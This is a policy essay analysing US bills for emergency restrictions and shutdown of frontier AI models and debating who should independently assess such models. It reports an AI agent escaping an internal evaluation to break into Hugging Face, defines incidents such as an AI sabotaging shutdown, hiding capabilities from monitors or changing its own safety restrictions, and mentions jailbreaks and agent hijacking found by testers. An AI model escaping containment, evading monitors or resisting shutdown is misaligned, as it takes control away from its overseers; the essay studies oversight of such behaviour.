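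Letting the Secretary decide alone may avoid days of waiting for a colleague's signature, and voters would know whom to blame. Giving the Under Secretary a veto would add little independence, since the Secretary chooses the Under Secretary and both work for the president. But a requirement to publish the Under Secretary's advice would add almost no delay and would show whether the Secretary had overruled the specialists.

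The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary would rule on it and could appoint the hearing officer, so the hearing would be a reconsideration rather than an independent review. The Administrative Procedure Act's rule separating investigators from hearing officers would probably not apply, because the bill does not call for a decision "on the record".

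At the hearing the Secretary has the burden of proof, but only has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. Federal procurement rules use it to mean information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. A low standard seems right for the first days of an emergency, but it is harder to defend a month later, when the same hearing can allow a final order.

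The developer would have a stronger right to see the evidence than Ralls had in the wind farm case. The Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order, and the hearing provision has no exception for secrets. If an intelligence service had seen a foreign group using a bypass, the Secretary would have to reveal that or leave it out of the case. The government would probably want this changed before the bill became law.

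### From the order to a court

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice (Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes in June), a chance to repair the model and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent to allow them. The order must describe the problem, any repair that would solve it and the conditions for lifting the order.

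Except for certain constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The timing of that review therefore depends partly on when the developer requests a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the ruling, whichever comes first, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force.

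| | Hearing sought on day 10 | Hearing sought on day 1 | No hearing sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary's ruling due | Day 40 | Day 31 | No ruling |
| Final order possible, and with it court review | After the ruling, so by day 40 | After the ruling, so by day 31 | From day 11 |
| Provisional order lapses without a final order | Day 45 | Day 38 | Day 45 |
| Final order lapses, if issued on the day in the second row | Day 130 | Day 121 | Day 101 |

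Applying on the first day brings court review forward by up to nine days but gives the developer less time to prepare. The developer may reach court fastest by not requesting a hearing. This is risky because the Secretary could still wait until just before day 45 to issue the final order, and the developer would have given up its right to see the evidence at a hearing.

The Secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding on current facts. A second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. A newly discovered bypass would probably qualify, so the Secretary could issue a new provisional order each time researchers found one.

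After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge would review whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful. Under export law, Anthropic could not get even that review in June. But the bill lets the judge stay a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary or unlawful, whereas judges can normally grant a temporary stay if the challenger will probably win. If the court took 60 days, a developer that sought its hearing on day 10 could wait until about day 100 for relief.

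### The June controls under this timetable

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, until 30 June. If Lutnick had used a provisional order instead, and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next morning, his ruling would have been due on 13 July. Unless he had ruled unusually fast, no judge would have examined the order while it was in force.

If a provisional order ends without a final order, the FRONTIER Act gives the developer no way to challenge its legality in court afterwards. A Secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on weak evidence, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge.

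The bill would have left Anthropic worse off in one respect. Under export law, it could have gone to court immediately to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Under the bill, it would have had to wait for a final order before arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The exception for constitutional claims covers an argument that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. It doesn't clearly cover an argument that the government used a valid power to punish a company for its opinions, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won in California. A judge might read the exception broadly, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims.

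The bill would have helped Anthropic more outside court. Lutnick would have had to state his basis and conditions on the first day and send congressional committees a copy of the order within three days. In reality, members of Congress were still asking in August who had evaluated the models. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted as soon as its new filter worked, and Lutnick would have had 14 days to answer. He would have had to lift the order if Anthropic had met his conditions or the imminent risk had passed.

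The 45 days are half the 90 that the Supreme Court accepted for the suspended banker in Iowa, although a grand jury had already looked at his case. Emergency orders in aviation are reviewed sooner, with a separate agency ruling within about a week on whether there is an emergency. Adding such a ruling to section 8 would matter more to a developer than shortening the hearing by a few days.

### Would the exclusivity clause have stopped the June letter?

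These protections would be worth little if the government could use another law instead. Section 8(l) is meant to prevent this by making section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, may limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, describes the clause in much the same terms.

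Lutnick's letter restricted the release of a frontier model on the stated grounds of the risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries and export controls on emerging technology. A foreign intelligence service could use a model to sort intercepted messages for years without killing anyone or destroying any property. On those grounds, the letter would probably have fallen outside the clause, so Lutnick could have sent it even if the FRONTIER Act had been in force.

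Anthropic could have replied that the clause also covers an action that rests only "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. Officials on 12 June were worried about a way to bypass the filters against cyberattacks, and most of the reported talks afterwards concerned those filters. A court could conclude that the military intelligence rationale was a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the same department's explanation for a citizenship question on the census because the evidence did not match it. But judges rarely reject a department's stated reason as a pretext, and they are usually more cautious about national security.

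Anthropic would also have had to show that officials feared a catastrophe as the bill defines it, and the government could answer that it was worried about a large number of smaller attacks. Awkwardly, the clause makes an official who believes that a model could kill hundreds of people use section 8, with its hearing and expiry dates, but lets one who claims a lesser danger send an export letter that has neither.

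Congress could widen the clause to cover any restriction based on what a model can do. But that might stop Commerce from keeping a model's weights away from a foreign army, which is an ordinary use of export controls. It might be better to apply section 8 to any order that cuts off users inside the United States. Section 8 would then have covered the June letter, which applied to foreign nationals living there, without affecting most export controls.

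Informal pressure would remain a problem under either wording, because a company could still choose to comply with a request like the one about GPT-5.6 even if the request were unenforceable.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the rules through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect networks and critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues recommended similar preparations under the name "deployment corrections", a term the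 bill also uses.

The rules would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary could change both definitions by rule.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has happened outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

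- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

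Only the second requires damage. The Secretary could therefore act on a model that concealed something from its monitors but hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act would not allow this without a risk of catastrophe. But the Secretary could not act on a danger that researchers had found and nobody had yet exploited. Amazon's discovery in June came from testing, so it would probably not have counted.

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order must be proportionate to the incident. The company then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order applies in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and the request counts as refused if no answer is given. The company therefore has a decision by day 7, but the person who issued the order makes that decision and may not give reasons.

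The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final order or even for the Secretary's answer. In this respect the AI Kill Switch Act, though shorter and rougher, protects developers better than the FRONTIER Act, under which a court may have to wait until day 40. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no burden of proof or standard of review, so the judges would probably ask whether the order was reasonable and lawful, as they usually do with agency decisions. In practice the company would have to show that the order was unreasonable or unlawful.

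The bill's most serious gap is that it sets no expiry date for orders. It also has no procedure for lifting an order after a repair. Suppose a company finds the cause of an incident on day 80 and fixes it by day 90. By then, the deadline for petitioning the D.C. Circuit has passed, and nothing in the bill requires the Secretary to reconsider the case. The company might persuade another court that the Secretary's inaction was unreasonable, but that could take months. Rules like those in section 8, with a 90-day limit and an answer to each application within 14 days, would largely solve the problem.

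| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Export order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has happened | Risk of military-intelligence use (stated ground) |
| Who assesses | Commerce, in consultation with its Under Secretary for AI Security | Homeland Security through CISA, in consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials | Not clear |
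| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Who reviews | The Secretary, then a district court after a final order | The same Secretary, and the D.C. Circuit | A court, on very limited grounds |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary at the hearing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | No limit, but lifted after 18 days |

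A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. The Attorney General would have to ask a court to impose the FRONTIER Act penalty, while the Secretary of Homeland Security could impose the AI Kill Switch Act penalty after a hearing. A company might cite *SEC v. Jarkesy* to argue that it is entitled to a jury before it pays. Only the FRONTIER Act adds prison terms, of up to 10 years, for wilful violations.

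### A test case: the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face two days before both bills appeared. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to such an incident. The bill excludes structured testing, and the break-in began during an internal evaluation. The bill also covers systems that a company offers to others, whereas the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

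The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agent got out, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as work in a controlled environment. That reading is reasonable, but the requirement that the company offer the system to others would still apply.

The FRONTIER Act fits the incident better in one way, because it covers internal use and models that evade their developer's control. But Commerce would also need to find a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in apparently caused no harm on that scale, so officials would have to argue that the same model could cause that much harm in future.

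Because of the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could require precautions before a test begins, whereas an emergency order can only respond to a danger Commerce already knows about.

### Supporters and critics

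Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, lead the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte says the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

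Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A regulator that can't act early may wait too long, or may interpret "imminent" too broadly and include problems that a smaller measure would solve.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so the government needs clear authority to shut down a rogue model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough to stop a break-in, and more likely to misuse it. He also fears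 that companies would do only what the rules require instead of competing on safety.

His point about speed is persuasive for a fast attack, since officials have to learn of an incident and consult two other departments before they act, but less so for a system that keeps running for days after the first damage. The duty to build shutdown controls would also help a company that wanted to act before an order arrived. The introduced text has a drafting date of 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, although Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

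Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget (*AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*) that she expects some opposition because the controls are costly and difficult to add to existing systems. She thinks the revenue threshold will exclude most companies that only use AI from the bill.

### Other answers to the question of who decides

A bill of 10 November from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the government review models before release. The National Security Agency would get 30 days to test a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would therefore come close to deciding whether a model can be released, as well as assessing it. But if it missed its deadline, the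 developer could go ahead, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act inaction would favour the government.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would move the main decision to Congress. According to Reason, the bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress would decide in advance that all such systems pose an intolerable risk. The remaining question, whether a particular system has one of the traits, would be mostly factual.

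### Where the bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a wider package could reach a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The changes it describes concern state law, incident reporting and AI systems that help build new models.

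The AI Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair in November, wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. After that, sponsors would have to reintroduce either bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a veto without Republican votes. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for AI legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

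## Who can assess a frontier model independently of its maker and of the government?

Both House bills would let a Secretary restrict a model, but the Secretary would need someone else to assess how dangerous it is. The people who know a frontier model best work for the company that sells it. The US government has its own testers, but they work for the Commerce Department, whose Secretary would issue the orders under the FRONTIER Act. Private assessors work for neither the developer nor the government, but they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money.

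| | Developer's own staff | Government institute | Private assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly everything, including unreleased models | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Anything from a few tests to almost an employee's access |
| Skill | Best knowledge of the model | Strong on security, with access to secret intelligence | Strong on particular questions, but few people |
| Funding | The developer | Taxes | The developer, donors or both |
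| Power | Advises the executives who decide | Advises developers and ministers | Can publish, within agreed limits |

### Inside the companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff specialists assess the risks of the company's models and draft a report every three to six months. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors, normally see the report only after this decision.

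At Anthropic, the two executives who want to know whether they can release a model also judge whether the evidence about it is good enough. However, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Staff can criticise an assessment but cannot veto it. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a 2025 report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic showed it a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, according to METR (2025).

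Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control over safety and security decisions when the company restructured. It therefore thinks the nonprofit is accountable for the decisions that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, such as how staff supervised an unreleased model.

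Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 is vaguer about who decides. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The model can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The company has several internal councils that could do this.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

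The frameworks scored particularly low on providing for people who could challenge management. The median score for having a senior risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company got more than 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final say, or a veto, over steps such as pausing development.

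These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They also don't measure how often anyone has changed an executive's mind. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study. The company used to promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but now says it can't commit to following its full safety recommendations unilaterally.

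### Government testers

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models and can find problems the developer has missed, but they can't order a developer to change or withdraw a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. CAISI's engineers first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but when the engineers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, about half of their attacks succeeded.

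The developer still controls what testers can check after an initial test. The UK institute found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A developer can also refuse to take part. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026.

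Voluntary testing is normal outside the United States and China too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer. Of these, only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study has the power to act on its findings.

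CAISI's independence is also limited because it belongs to the department that decides. Suppose its engineers find that a trick gives attackers little help, but the Secretary wants to withdraw the model anyway. The Secretary could ask for more tests until one supports the order, then publish only that result. A Secretary worried about American exports could also keep an alarming result secret. In the Fable 5 case, CAISI had published no result that outsiders could compare with the order.

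Keeping the testers close to the government also has advantages. They can see secret intelligence about attackers and, as the Red Book committee wanted, can test the measures the Secretary is considering. Congress could keep these advantages and still require CAISI to publish its findings under its own name within a few days of any order, leaving out only what would help attackers.

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has no specific power to withdraw a frontier model. Ministers there have no withdrawal order to defend, so they have less reason to influence the tests, but they also can't do much if the institute finds something alarming.

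### Licensed private assessors

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would examine only developers that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a licence as an independent verification organisation (IVO) must show the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it is independent of the AI industry, and must submit its test methods, its staff's qualifications and its plan for getting problems fixed. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous. But an IVO can keep its licence if it found the problem and the developer didn't make the recommended repair.

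The developer must give the IVO unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the wording before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The public gets a redacted version.

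Besides measuring, an IVO would have to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That judgment depends partly on how much risk to tolerate, which is a political question, so a private organisation would have given an opinion on it before the Secretary decided anything.

The developer also chooses its IVO. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of funding, but doesn't itself forbid a developer from paying an IVO more for a favourable report. It does forbid such payments to the auditors who check each year whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and it bars those auditors and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The Under Secretary could apply the same rules to IVOs, but a later Under Secretary could relax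 them.

If a catastrophe happens, nobody can sue the IVO for the losses unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A decent argument for this immunity is that a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, and the fear of lawsuits might stop good assessors from applying for a licence. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons for an assessor to be careful, and the main reason left is the threat of losing its licence.

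An IVO has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but that period starts only when the IVO concludes that there is such a risk. It could therefore spend a month running further tests without missing the deadline. Some of those tests may be necessary, but an IVO that is afraid of losing its only large client would also have a reason to keep testing.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

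A two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this matters. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on the trial and published the results in 2013.

Of 473 factories, 233 were randomly chosen for a new system. Each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

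Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the common fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Its design would also be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later, but two honest laboratories may disagree about whether a model helps an attacker. And random assignment does little if only three or four organisations can do the assessments. Even so, the size of the effect is a strong reason not to let a developer both choose and pay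 its IVO.

In American aircraft certification, many of the assessors work for the manufacturer. The FAA authorises Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether a new design meets FAA rules. For the 737 MAX, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to them, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed the planes' noses down. The FAA's engineers had not fully understood that software.

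A House committee that investigated the crashes found a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees had far better access than any outsider and could formally refuse to approve a design, but they depended on Boeing for their careers.

The FAA had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who do the delegated work, and banned manufacturers from interfering with them. An AI regulator would face the same shortage of experts and might have to rely on developers' staff. It could at least choose those staff and keep the most dangerous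 questions for its own engineers.

### Outside evaluators at a company desk

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to change how outside evaluators work with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should work inside the company with access like an employee's and publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise about access. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

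The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in negotiations in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that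 is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it depends less on any one client, but it still needs developers to give it access.

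OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers only that run at first |
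| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Critics also say assessors have less access than employees. Assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

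Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Even good access helps little if the assessor has too few people. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

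Outside reviewers have nevertheless disagreed with developers in public. METR (2026) concluded in May that the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR could not make Anthropic change its plans.

### Should an assessor be able to stop a release?

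*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a serious gap in independent control of AI models. It defines control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge a decision and stop the system while stopping it still helps, with consequences for people who fail to act. Today companies build models and decide what to do with them, while independent evaluators can examine them and issue warnings. An outsider who finds a serious danger depends on the company to listen or a government to act in time.

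They propose placing a supervisor inside each developer. The supervisor would have an employee's access, money from a fund that all the developers pay into, and the power to stop a short list of actions. The list could include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. A concern would go first to a senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The chief executive could not dismiss the person with the power to stop these actions.

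A contract could create this arrangement now, and a law could later make it permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that New York's banks supervised each other by agreement before the United States had a central bank. They also recognise that a power is useless if nobody dares to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

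One reason to keep assessors out of decisions is legitimacy. METR's staff, like the scientists in *Pfizer*, do not answer to voters. If they could block a model that hospitals want, they would be deciding on everyone else's behalf how to weigh patients' interests against the risk of attacks. An assessor who has stopped a release also has a reason to defend the finding that led to it, as the deputy minister in the invented case had a reason to defend her order. And engineers may talk less openly to someone who can shut down their project.

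The Gujarat trial partly supports this side. The auditors could not close factories, yet their reports led factories to pollute less. But the regulator that received the reports could close factories. Boeing's employees had the formal power to refuse approval but little independence. The two cases suggest that an assessor needs independence more than a veto, provided someone else can act on the findings.

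Banking fits that arrangement better than *Who Can Say No?* implies. An examiner who works inside a bank reports to a public authority, which decides whether to restrict the bank. The equivalent for AI would be evaluators who work inside the developer and a regulator with the power to restrict it.

The OpenAI incident also supports the proposal less than it seems to. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with the power to stop the tests would first have needed to understand what the traffic meant, so having more people read the logs might have helped more than a veto.

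However, the gap is real when no public official can act in time, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If an evaluator discovers on a Saturday night that agents are escaping from a test, a report published on Monday is of little use.

A short pause could deal with such cases without giving an assessor the final decision. A public rule would list the conditions for a pause in advance, such as an agent accessing outside systems without permission. The assessor could then stop that activity for 72 hours, and a public official would have to confirm the pause or let it end. If a pause would cost the company $5 million a day and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the pause is worthwhile if a real danger would do more than $150 million of damage in those three days.

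The rule would leave the assessor some discretion, because someone still has to judge whether a condition applies. It would also need a check on assessors who raise too many false alarms, such as a tribunal that reviews each pause afterwards. Until there is a law, a developer would have to accept the pause by contract, which it could later refuse to renew. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced so far give evaluators no such power.
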